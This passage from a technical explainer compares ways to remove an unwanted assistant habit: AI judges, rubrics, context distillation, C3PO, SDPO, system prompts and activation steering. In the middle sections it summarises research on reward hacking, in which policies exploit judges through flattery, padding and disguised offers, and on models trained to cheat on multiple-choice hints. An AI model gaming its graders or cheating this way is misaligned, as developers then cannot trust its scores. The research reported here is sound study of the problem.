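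Models can write the rubrics too. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 medical prompts with model-written rubrics, then scored it on 500 new prompts with expert-written rubrics. Training with its rubrics gave better test results than training with those from the strongest earlier method. But the same model applied the rubrics in training and in the test, so any mistake it makes consistently could have raised both scores.

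### When a judge has to learn from an expert

Some qualities are hard to put into a rule. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) covers two tasks that depend on such qualities, writing short stories and planning the first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal. It addresses the case where a few human experts can judge the answers well but don't have time to read the roughly 100,000 that a training run produces.

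In the experiments, a strong model stood in for the experts. Claude Opus 4.1 judged stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. The strong model wrote a detailed critique of an answer and gave the answer a score from 0 to 100. A weaker judge, built from the same model as the policy, learned from these critiques and scored the rollouts during training.

While the policy trained against this judge, the expert scored about 100 fresh answers at regular intervals. When those scores began to fall, a sign of over-optimisation, the researchers paused training, had the expert review a new batch of the policy's answers, and updated the judge before continuing. Over-optimisation was less of a problem with fine-tuned judges, so the researchers updated those every few hundred steps instead.

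Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each kind of judge recovered and how many fewer expert reviews it needed.

| Judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's instructions, with no feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Prompted with feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
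| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For the prompted judge, a strong model read ten graded answers and wrote a rubric describing the expert's taste. The researchers generated up to 20 rubrics at a time and kept the three that agreed best with the expert. For the stories, this took about 3,000 expert reviews, most of them used to choose between rubrics and watch for over-optimisation. Rewriting the rubric later in training hardly helped. For Haiku, the rubrics did no better than the plain instructions, perhaps because the stronger model could already judge fairly well without them.

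Fine-tuning taught the judge to write critiques like the expert's. Even the smallest run for stories used many critiques, 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more at each refresh, because fine-tuning on too few examples made the Qwen judge agree with the expert less than before. The refreshes also mattered. When the researchers restarted the policy from scratch, judges from the second and third rounds recovered the entire gain, but a judge that had seen only the original model's answers did not.

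The critiques seem to have been more useful than the scores. A judge given critiques but no scores did as well as one given both. A judge trained only on scores, with as much data as the largest run, was over-optimised within 200 steps of every refresh. That judge also produced a number directly instead of writing a critique first, so some of its weakness may come from skipping the reasoning.

Ye and Benton tried having the expert review the answers on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced a better judge than random selection. This doesn't necessarily contradict the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues got from choosing uncertain pairs, because Ye and Benton tested selection only for prompted judges, which can take in five or ten examples at a time. Two prompts written from the same examples also differed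 more than the selection methods did.

They also worked out when a judge should be good enough. For a small training step, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

η · average of ( A_expert × A_judge )

where η is the step size and each A is how far an answer scores above or below the average for its prompt. If the judge and the expert tend to favour the same answers, the product is positive on average and training should help. In practice, the formula usually predicted an improvement even while the expert's score was falling. One likely reason is that the policy can suddenly become incoherent or far too wordy, which small-step approximations miss. Measuring the agreement cleanly took about 1,000 expert reviews, so checking a judge of this kind can cost as much as a small labeling project.

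These savings apply when the goal is to improve as much as possible on one task. The story runs had no KL penalty, and the researchers did not try to keep other behaviour fixed. The expert was also a language model, which is probably more consistent than a group of people. Each method had only one or two runs.

### A judge for closing offers

Closing offers are much easier to judge than short stories. The judge only has to decide whether the answer ends with an offer of further help and whether this user needs one. A person would do just as well, but an AI judge is cheap enough to check every rollout. At 30 seconds per rollout and $15 an hour, it would cost about $32,000 to have people check as many rollouts as InstructGPT's training used. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, an 8-billion-parameter judge would cost about $7.

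The developer also chooses the size of the penalty. Detecting an offer that appears in 1% of answers takes about 2,500 rollouts with a penalty of 0.2, the reward gap assumed so far, but only about 100 with a penalty of 1. A larger penalty, however, increases the effect of every mistake the judge makes.

The first question is easy, so a judge's mistakes are likely to come on the second. Suppose the penalty divides the odds of an offer by 25 wherever the judge considers it unneeded, and the judge misreads the same 6% of prompts every time. Unneeded offers then fall from 20% to about 2%, and useful ones from 80% to 76%. If it misreads 25% of prompts, unneeded offers fall only to about 6%, while useful ones fall to 63%. These figures leave out spillover from one prompt to another. The two error rates are those of the largest and second-largest judges that OpenAI tested, which were right 94% and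 75% of the time. The smallest was right only 44% of the time. A rule that distinguishes the egg question from the landlord question therefore needs either a capable judge or wording with enough examples for a weaker one.

If the judge is a copy of the policy, it may share the policy's mistakes. For example, an assistant may offer recipes after every cooking question because the underlying model rates such offers as helpful, and the same model could then fail to penalize them when it acts as judge. Clearer instructions to the judge help only if the developer knows where the model goes wrong. Developers can also use judges from different model families. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the choice of judge alone can substantially change the quality of the trained policy, and that a small group of judges works better than a single judge. Its method also uses disagreement between judges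 in the training signal.

A capable judge can still be exploited. The policy might replace "Would you like some breakfast recipes?" with "Boiled eggs are also the start of several great breakfasts", which prompts the user to ask for more without technically making an offer. Experiments with rubrics show similar exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, much of the improvement measured by weak judges disappeared when stronger ones scored the same answers. Stronger judges reduced the exploitation but did not end it, and answers became less accurate and less concise even as rubric scores rose. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tricks that policies learn, including flattery, self-praise and padding, and gives judges known biases to study how reward hacking starts.

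Developers have several defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy cannot rely on one template that satisfies the whole rubric. This would do little for a single rule, because dropping the rule at some steps only weakens the penalty. Ordinary code is less susceptible to flattery than a language model, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using it wherever a criterion allows. A program could catch the common phrasings of an offer, and the judge could handle the rest. Moonshot combined code and judges in this way for Kimi K2's instruction-following tasks, and added a separate check for false claims of having followed an instruction.

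Stopping training early may be the best defence against the policy exploiting loopholes when the correction is small. *Rubric Dropout* found that exploitation sets in late in training. Cutting one habit from 20% to 1% should need far less training than making a model better at medicine, so the developer can stop before the policy has much time to find loopholes.

### The labels that remain

People have to decide whether the rule is right, because it contains only what the developer believed. A judge told to penalise unneeded offers will do so even if 45% of users like them, whereas ordinary comparisons at least measure how many people prefer each version.

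Developers then need to test the judge on cases that people have labeled. They can use the 500 labeled prompts from the previous section, provided these include enough cases of both kinds. If the judge makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases, its error rate is probably below 1%. Developers have to set aside some labels for this test, because if they rewrite the judge's instructions until it passes a set of cases, its score on those cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. OpenAI used 351 of its 518 labeled answers to refine the instructions and kept 167 for testing.

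A judge that does well in tests before training may not stay accurate, because the policy's answers change. People therefore need to read fresh rollouts throughout training, including both some that the judge penalised and some that it approved, since a successful trick will be among the approved ones. If a trick appears in 5% of answers, a batch of 100, as in Ye and Benton's checks, has less than a 1% chance of containing no examples of it.

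Finally, people have to compare the corrected assistant with the old one on ordinary prompts. By the earlier rule, they would need about 790 comparisons, costing about $1,400, to detect an overall loss in quality equivalent to a reward gap of 0.2. This is now the most expensive human work in the correction, and it would still miss a change as rare as the goblins.

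## Can a written correction be trained in directly?

If a language model follows the rule about closing offers when the rule is in its prompt, the developer can train it to give the same answers without the rule. The model's own answers become the training data, so nobody has to compare answers. The main difficulty is that a model often applies a short instruction more widely than its author intended.

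### Context distillation

The basic method is context distillation, which Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, credit to Anthropic researchers in 2021. The developer adds an instruction z to many different prompts and samples an answer y to each. The developer then deletes the instruction and fine-tunes the model on the bare prompts and the answers, minimising

loss = − average of log π(y | x)

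For closing offers, z would be the sentence "Do not end with an offer of further help unless the user needs one". After training, the model should answer as if it had just read that sentence.

The model wrote the examples itself, so they contain less irrelevant detail for it to learn than a person's would. Its explanation of how to boil an egg is close to what it would have written anyway, so the main consistent difference to learn is the missing offer.

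However, training also copies the prompted model's mistakes. If the instruction makes the model stop offering to write to the landlord, the fine-tuned model will stop too.

### C3PO and the scope of a correction

Stephan and colleagues, at Stanford, built a method called C3PO to deal with this problem. One of their pieces of feedback asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone and no explanation. C3PO turns it into training data as follows:

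1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the feedback might matter, such as data structures in various languages.
2. GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts for each category, such as "How can I implement backprop in Python?" It also writes near-scope prompts, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?", which mention similar things but don't call for the change. Out-of-scope prompts, such as a question about the Haitian revolution, come from a general collection.
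3. The model being corrected answers every prompt in its usual way. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
4. The developer trains the model with DPO to prefer each revised answer to the original. On the near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, the developer trains it to reproduce its original answers.

The combined loss is

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_copy(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_copy(near-scope)

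L_copy is the fine-tuning loss given above, applied to the original answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Each piece of feedback required only one sentence from a human and used about 960 prompts of each kind. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, generating the answers and training a 7-billion-parameter model on them would cost less than a dollar, not counting GPT-4.

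C3PO doesn't need a judge because it always treats the revised answer as the better one. Let π⁺ be the model's behaviour when it revises and π₀ its ordinary behaviour. Stephan and colleagues show that such pairs fit the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of log(π⁺/π₀). Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · ( π⁺(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )^(1/β)

With β = 1, the best policy behaves exactly like the revising model. A smaller β exaggerates the change that revision makes. For example, if revision cuts offers from 20% of answers to 2% and alters nothing else, the best policy makes offers in 2% of answers at β = 1 and in about 0.2% at β = 0.5.

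The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on a Mistral model. They wrote half of the feedback themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The table gives average scores. Adherence is how much better the new answers follow the feedback on prompts it applies to, with a maximum of 1. Unwanted change is how much the answers shifted, toward or away from following the feedback, on prompts it doesn't apply to.

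| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Context distillation with copying on other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO reduces overgeneralisation by 30% compared with prompting. Their table shows a drop from 0.503 to 0.150, which is about 0.35 in absolute terms and 70% in relative terms. Adherence fell by about a sixth, which the researchers call minor, though it might matter to a developer who needs the habit gone.

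DPO on the in-scope pairs alone did badly in both columns, so the copying terms account for much of C3PO's success. But adherence dropped substantially under a stronger constraint that made the model match its full original probability distribution on out-of-scope prompts, instead of just reproducing sampled answers.

Researchers have trained separate low-rank adapters for two pieces of feedback, then added the adapters together. Across ten such pairs, the combined model followed each piece almost as well as a model trained on that piece alone. A developer with several small corrections may therefore not have to retrain the model on all of them at once.

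GPT-4 writes the near-scope prompts, which determine where the scope ends. If it wrongly put the landlord question in scope, C3PO would train the model to stop making the useful offer. The 500 prompts that people labeled in the earlier example would be a good check on this boundary, and the developer could use some of them as near-scope prompts.

### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary context distillation trains a model on text that the prompted model wrote. In use, the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If it starts writing an offer, as it did before training, it has seen few examples of how to recover.

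Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the model being trained, called the student, write the answers without the instruction. A second model with the instruction in its prompt, called the teacher, computes how probable each possible next token is at every point in the student's answer. Training minimises the average, over tokens, of

KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_teacher(· | z, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

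The divergence is large where the student gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher, such as the first word of an unneeded offer.

Researchers at Microsoft tested this with long instructions optimised for particular tasks. On medical multiple-choice questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.4% without the instructions and 66.4% with them. Ordinary context distillation raised the score without instructions to 71.0%, and the on-policy version to 76.3%. The trained models probably beat the prompted one because they were also trained on medical questions. Each run took 50 steps with 128 answers per step, or 6,400 rollouts.

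The on-policy version also did less damage to the student's other abilities. After the researchers trained instructions for detecting harmful text into the student, it kept its original accuracy on medical questions, about 4 points above that of a student trained by the ordinary method. Keeping the teacher frozen was important. When the teacher changed along with the student, accuracy on a medical test fell from 56.8% to 50.0%.

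*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) reports a similar benefit from short instructions. When teachers saw a few reusable sentences about formatting, their students improved on the training task. Showing teachers the correct answer to each problem made students worse at other tasks, and the short instructions avoided most of that harm. This is encouraging for training in a correction that fits in one sentence.

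These studies measured whether the student could still do other tasks. C3PO's near-scope prompts are a harder test, because a model can keep all its medical knowledge and still stop offering to write to the landlord.

A better score doesn't prove that the model learned the instruction, either. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) found that even generic instructions with no task-specific knowledge could improve results, apparently by reducing the teacher model's uncertainty. A developer trying to correct a model's closing offers should therefore count them rather than rely on a general quality score.

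Leaving the instruction in the product's prompt after training can also make the student less accurate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, put the original instructions or hints back into the prompts of trained students. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups, and students got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without them. Ordinary training only controls the student's answers when the instruction is absent. Adding a penalty for answering differently when the instruction is present reduced these errors in 12 of the 14 set-ups.

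### Learning from feedback on one answer

Sometimes the developer's correction is a complaint about one answer, not a general rule. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which uses such complaints directly. In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one, and the feedback is "Don't include n."

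The model doesn't write a new answer. It processes the old one again with the feedback in its prompt, and each token gets its own score:

Aₜ = log( π(yₜ | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here f is the feedback. The score is negative if the feedback makes the token less likely and near zero if it makes no difference. In the Python example, the negative scores were mostly on the tokens that set the end of the range. Training then uses each token's score in the policy gradient instead of a single Ψ for the whole answer.

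In the egg example, suppose the model begins an offer 20% of the time after giving the cooking time, but only 2% of the time with "I only wanted the time" in its context. The first token of an offer gets a score of log(0.02/0.2), or −2.3, while stopping there would get log(0.98/0.8), or +0.2. The tokens that give the cooking time score near zero. SDPO can therefore separate the offer from the cooking time with one rollout instead of many, if the model understands the complaint.

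On a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% accuracy when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts. It also did slightly less harm to other abilities, as the average score on four other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO.

SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This makes sense because the model has to work out from the feedback what it did wrong.

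All of these results come from programming, science questions and software tool use, where answers can be checked. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and correct solutions from the model's other attempts. These results don't show that SDPO can change an assistant's manner.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, addressed that question more directly by using the user's next message as the feedback. They simulated a user who liked concise, casual summaries and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the user's replies. After 50 exchanges, its summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon changed back.

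This is far fewer than the thousands of comparisons in many RLHF projects. But another language model simulated the user and judged the results, so the feedback was probably more consistent than people's would be. The preferred style was also the same for every summary, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could learn when a preference doesn't apply.

The researchers also trained on about 14,000 real conversations, without asking anyone to label them. Most general test scores rose a little, though a 4-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding prompts. When a user changed the subject, the token scores were close to zero, so the message had little effect on training. Users often send replies such as "just the answer, please", which could provide free feedback on closing offers. But users could also steer the model toward unsafe behaviour, a risk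 that Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge.

Other methods train on written criticism of answers to tasks with no single right answer. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes DITTO, in which an AI judge criticises an answer, the model tries again with the criticism in its prompt, and training uses both attempts. On ten tests of simulating human behaviour, DITTO averaged 0.726, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 for the untrained model, though it scored lower than GRPO on two of the tests. DITTO still needs a numerical score for each attempt, so the judge has to write criticism as well as score the answers.

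In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model on answers paired with the feedback each one received, without converting that feedback to a score. They then ask the model for answers that would earn positive feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a spectrum from methods like this one, which keep the whole critique, to methods like RLHF, which reduce it to a single score.

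SDPO's token scores can also be misleading. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, found that the scores sometimes reward stock phrases, such as "To solve this problem efficiently", as much as the choice of algorithm. They fix this by having the teacher score the same answer after an unrelated question and subtracting part of that score from the original. This suits programming, but it might weaken a correction of style, where the wanted change is often the same for many questions.

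### Using a stronger teacher

The teacher can also be a larger model, as it usually is in on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the stronger model's probabilities show which tokens it would have been more likely to produce at each point. The developer needs access to a stronger model but no reward model or human labels. Shen, Huang and colleagues point out that the teacher's quality also limits how good the student can become.

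A stronger teacher is most useful when the student can't follow the instruction even with help. Ye and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model write notes on how to solve mathematics problems. Smaller models could do worse with those notes in their prompts, but they improved when the larger model was given the notes and used as their teacher.

A larger teacher is poorly suited to a small correction because training pulls the student toward everything the teacher would write, including its tone and word choice. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with the instruction in its prompt, the two differ only in what the instruction changes. The copy is therefore the better teacher if the model already follows the rule when prompted.

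### How few examples are enough?

The simplest approach is to write a small set of good answers and fine-tune the model on them. In 2021, OpenAI's PALMS project used fewer than 100 examples to change how GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive topics. In 2023, the LIMA project turned a pre-trained model into a capable assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen examples. LIMA's explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis, was that the model already has the knowledge, so such training mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

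More recent evidence supports using small datasets to train style. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) wanted to make a voice assistant sound conversational. They had a Gemini model write questions and answers based on Wikipedia and kept only answers that passed an automatic test of reading ease. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 of these examples made over 90% of its answers conversational in most configurations. Using more than 1,000 examples added little.

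The researchers, who work at the company Restack, judged success with an easier version of the same reading test, so the result partly shows that the model learned to write short words and sentences. A hundred examples can evidently change a style, but the researchers wanted the new tone everywhere. A correction with exceptions also needs examples of those exceptions.

A correction also has to last, because developers often keep training a model after they fix it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of ignoring the hints, and measured how often a hint changed a right answer to the wrong one it pointed to. For GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 70.3%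 to 5.9%, below the 26.1% measured before the model learned to cheat. Its accuracy on questions without hints returned to the original level.

The habit partly returned with further training. Training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised the rate to 11.1%, and training on 2,000 new examples of cheating raised it to 35.5%. Correction by reinforcement learning with GRPO was no more durable, with rates of 12.4% and 36.3% after the same further training.

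He and colleagues got better results with a method called PEARL, which starts some rollouts partway through a cheating answer and rewards the model for recovering. With PEARL, the cheating rate was 2.0% at first, 4.1% after the unrelated training and 21.8% after the new cheating examples. But on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fine-tuned correction barely weakened after unrelated training (cheating rose from 3.9% to 4.5%), and it withstood the 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did. Whichever method they use, developers have to retest the correction after each later stage of training.

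Reports of success with very few examples can also be wrong. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to fix this. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. The same could happen with closing offers if every example without an offer were also unusually short.

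The financial advice case also shows that a narrow set of examples can have broad effects, which is called emergent misalignment. Researchers still disagree about why it happens, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Most known cases involve harmful training data, so plain answers about eggs are much less likely to cause it. But the uncertainty is a good reason to include ordinary prompts with unchanged answers, as C3PO does.

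### When a sentence can replace comparisons

A developer can check with little effort whether these methods are likely to work by putting the rule in the prompt and counting offers on both egg-like and landlord-like questions. If the model gets both kinds right, it can generate as many training examples as the developer wants. Human comparisons would then be a slow and noisy way to train in a rule the model can already follow. If the model gets the egg questions right but drops the useful offers, the developer can clarify the rule, or use C3PO with near-scope prompts that people have checked.

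RLHF has an advantage when people know what they like but can't describe it. As Ye and Benton found with short stories, written instructions alone may capture little of an expert's taste, which makes them a poor basis for context distillation. People can still pick the better of two stories, and a reward model can learn from those choices.

The other difficult case is behaviour that the model rarely manages even when asked. Suppose an assistant finds the real flaw in a mathematical proof only once in 100 attempts. Context distillation would mostly train it on the 99 failures. Reinforcement learning can use the one success, if somebody or something can recognise it. A batch of 64 rollouts has about a 47% chance of containing at least one success.

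## When is a prompt or a change to the model's activations enough?

The methods described so far all change the model's weights. A developer can instead put the rule in the prompt of every conversation or adjust the model's activations while it runs. Neither requires human comparisons, and the developer can undo either by deleting a few lines. A prompt can include an exception such as "unless the user needs one", but an ordinary steering vector cannot. The prompt is therefore the better place to start for closing offers.

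### A rule in the system prompt

The system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation. OpenAI's instruction to limit goblins in Codex was a fix of this kind. The rule about closing offers adds about 15 tokens to every request. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, processing them would cost about $670 per billion requests for an 8-billion-parameter model and $67,000 for an 800-billion-parameter one.

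A bigger problem is that the model may apply the rule too widely, as Stephan and colleagues found. It may also miss the rule among the others in a long system prompt. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three commercial models one to twenty random instructions at a time, such as using the word "therefore" or writing at most 50 words. The models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With twenty, they followed 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 43% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 20% (GPT-5-mini).

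Part of this drop was unavoidable because some instructions contradict each other. But the models also failed at possible combinations, such as writing exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions. A rule against closing offers could fail in the same way if another line asks the assistant to be proactive. Stating which rule takes priority may help. When a language model rewrote the lists to merge overlapping instructions and settle conflicts, the share of instructions that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11 percentage points, while Sonnet showed no reliable change.

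Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested longer lists of rules on newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of its answers when there were 10 rules, in 24% when there were 40, and in none when there were 80. This measure is strict because an answer fails if it breaks even one rule. If the failures were independent, 24% would mean that the model broke each of the 40 rules only about 3.5% of the time. That rate is probably acceptable to a developer who cares about only one habit.

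*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews research on how models fail to follow instructions. When models had to do a second task at the same time, compliance fell most for requirements about the end of the answer, by up to 50%, while compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. A rule against closing offers is both a prohibition and a requirement about the end of the answer, so it is hard to guess how much compliance with it would fall. Compliance also fell in long conversations, by more than 11% over 50 turns even for a single constraint. Repeating the instructions at the end of the input can raise compliance, and did so by 22 percentage points in one test.

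A developer who can change the model's internal computations can also increase its attention to the system prompt. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a test of this on a small Qwen model, with the system prompt "answer only in French" and a user who wrote in English. The model stayed in French throughout 78% of eight-turn conversations without the change, and throughout 84% to 91% with it. Each setting had only 32 conversations, so the improvement could be due to chance.

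### Adding a vector to the activations

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes it to the next layer. Activation steering shifts these numbers in a direction associated with a behaviour:

1. The developer collects pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour, such as answers with and without a closing offer.
2. The model reads the texts, and the developer records the activations at one layer, usually near the middle.
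3. The developer averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is the steering vector.
4. While the model answers users, a few lines of code add a multiple of this vector at the same layer.

In symbols, with h for the activations,

v = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it)

h′ = h + α · v

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only three, averaging (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) for texts with an offer and (0.3, 0.2, −0.1) for texts without one. The vector is the difference, (0.6, 0, −0.3). With α = −0.5, the code adds (−0.3, 0, 0.15), so activations of (1.0, 0.5, −0.2) become (0.7, 0.5, −0.05).

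Activation steering needs little data. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used about 50 pairs of texts per behaviour. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, used 72 pairs written by a language model. The developer already knows which texts show the behaviour, so nobody has to choose between them.

Averaging over many pairs comes from contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues, 2023). Turner and colleagues used a single pair in another method that year. Averaging reduces the influence of quirks in any one pair, but the vector still includes every way in which the two groups differ on average, as Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locus*. If the answers without offers are also shorter, steering toward them will make the model's answers shorter too.

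Persona vectors, a 2025 extension, apply the same subtraction to character traits. Lambert explains that the developer only has to describe a trait in words, and the rest is automatic. Subtracting the vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Developers can also use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present.

Steering doesn't always work. In tests by Tallini and colleagues, the standard method cut one model's sycophancy score from 57 to 42, but another model's rose from 81 to 83. The steering strength also has to be right. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that weak steering had little effect and strong steering made the text incoherent.

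A model can also partly undo the steering. When researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B toward unrelated topics, it interrupted itself and gave a better answer in 3.8% of cases, compared with under 1% for smaller models. Adding an instruction to get back on track raised this to 14.8%, so a prompt can work against a steering vector. Steering against closing offers would probably trigger this less often, because it doesn't take the answer off topic.

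### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting has mostly done better than changing activations on benchmarks. *AxBench* (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that simple baselines beat steering with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted this by showing that, with a better way of choosing and labelling features, steering with sparse autoencoders came close to fine-tuning with low-rank adapters.

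*AxBench* measured only two kinds of side effect, loss of fluency and failure to address the request. Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, mathematics, safety and bias, and compared 23 methods on two Gemma models. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. The table shows some of their results for the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters. All three measures range from 0 to 2.

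| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Standard steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Steering with a learned strength for each token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The standard vector did worse than the prompt on all three measures. But the task was to add a concept to answers about something else, so some loss of relevance was likely with any method. Removing a closing offer might do less damage.

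The last row uses the method from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026). They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas standard steering pushes equally on every token. Their method learns from prompted answers how hard to push at each token. This should suit closing offers, because the model needs a push only where an offer might begin. The method still has to learn from examples where an offer would be useful.

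Steering can do better than prompting when the model can't reliably do what the prompt asks. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could judge an argument's logic without being swayed by how believable its conclusion was. In English, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 82% when prompted to reason step by step, 95% with steering, and 99% with fine-tuning. But strong steering sharply reduced performance on factual questions.

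### What else changes when a developer steers one behaviour?

Ong and colleagues measured side effects among 67 behaviours, from empathy and humour to refusing risky requests, in three open-weight models with 4, 7 and 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours had a vector that reliably changed them. They applied each of these vectors on 96 prompts at five strengths, which ranged from suppressing the behaviour to amplifying it. Another language model scored the answers for all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

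Steering one behaviour also significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, or 33% to 50% of those tested. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, and the largest exceeded one point. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain these side effects.

One of the behaviours, initiative, is the extent to which an answer includes next steps and suggestions that the user did not request, which is close to the habit of making closing offers. In the smallest model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9. Raising initiative from its lowest to its highest setting also raised the score for concrete examples by 0.91 points. A developer who turned initiative down to remove closing offers would probably get answers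 with fewer examples.

The side effects followed a few broad patterns. One, ranging from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in all three models. It covers initiative, explanation and examples, so those behaviours tend to increase or decrease together.

The effects were often asymmetric. In the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects in opposite directions. Developers sometimes look for side effects by measuring how similar two steering vectors are. That similarity is the same whichever behaviour they steer, so it can't predict when the effects will differ. The best measure of this kind explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

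Ong and colleagues then tried to predict side effects without steering the model. Using between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, they estimated a matrix W that describes how activations at the steered layer carry through to a later layer. For each behaviour j, they also found a direction rⱼ that detects it at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

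(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

In the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, this predicted the right direction 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of side effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, which is weaker than the researchers' description of side effects as largely predictable suggests. A simple list of the behaviours that react most to steering in general was better at identifying the largest effects, although making that list requires steering experiments. The scores are also uncertain. When a person rated answers for 15 of the behaviours, the ratings closely matched the judge's ranking for only four. The predictions are therefore most useful for deciding which behaviours to test first.

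### Training one layer to limit the damage

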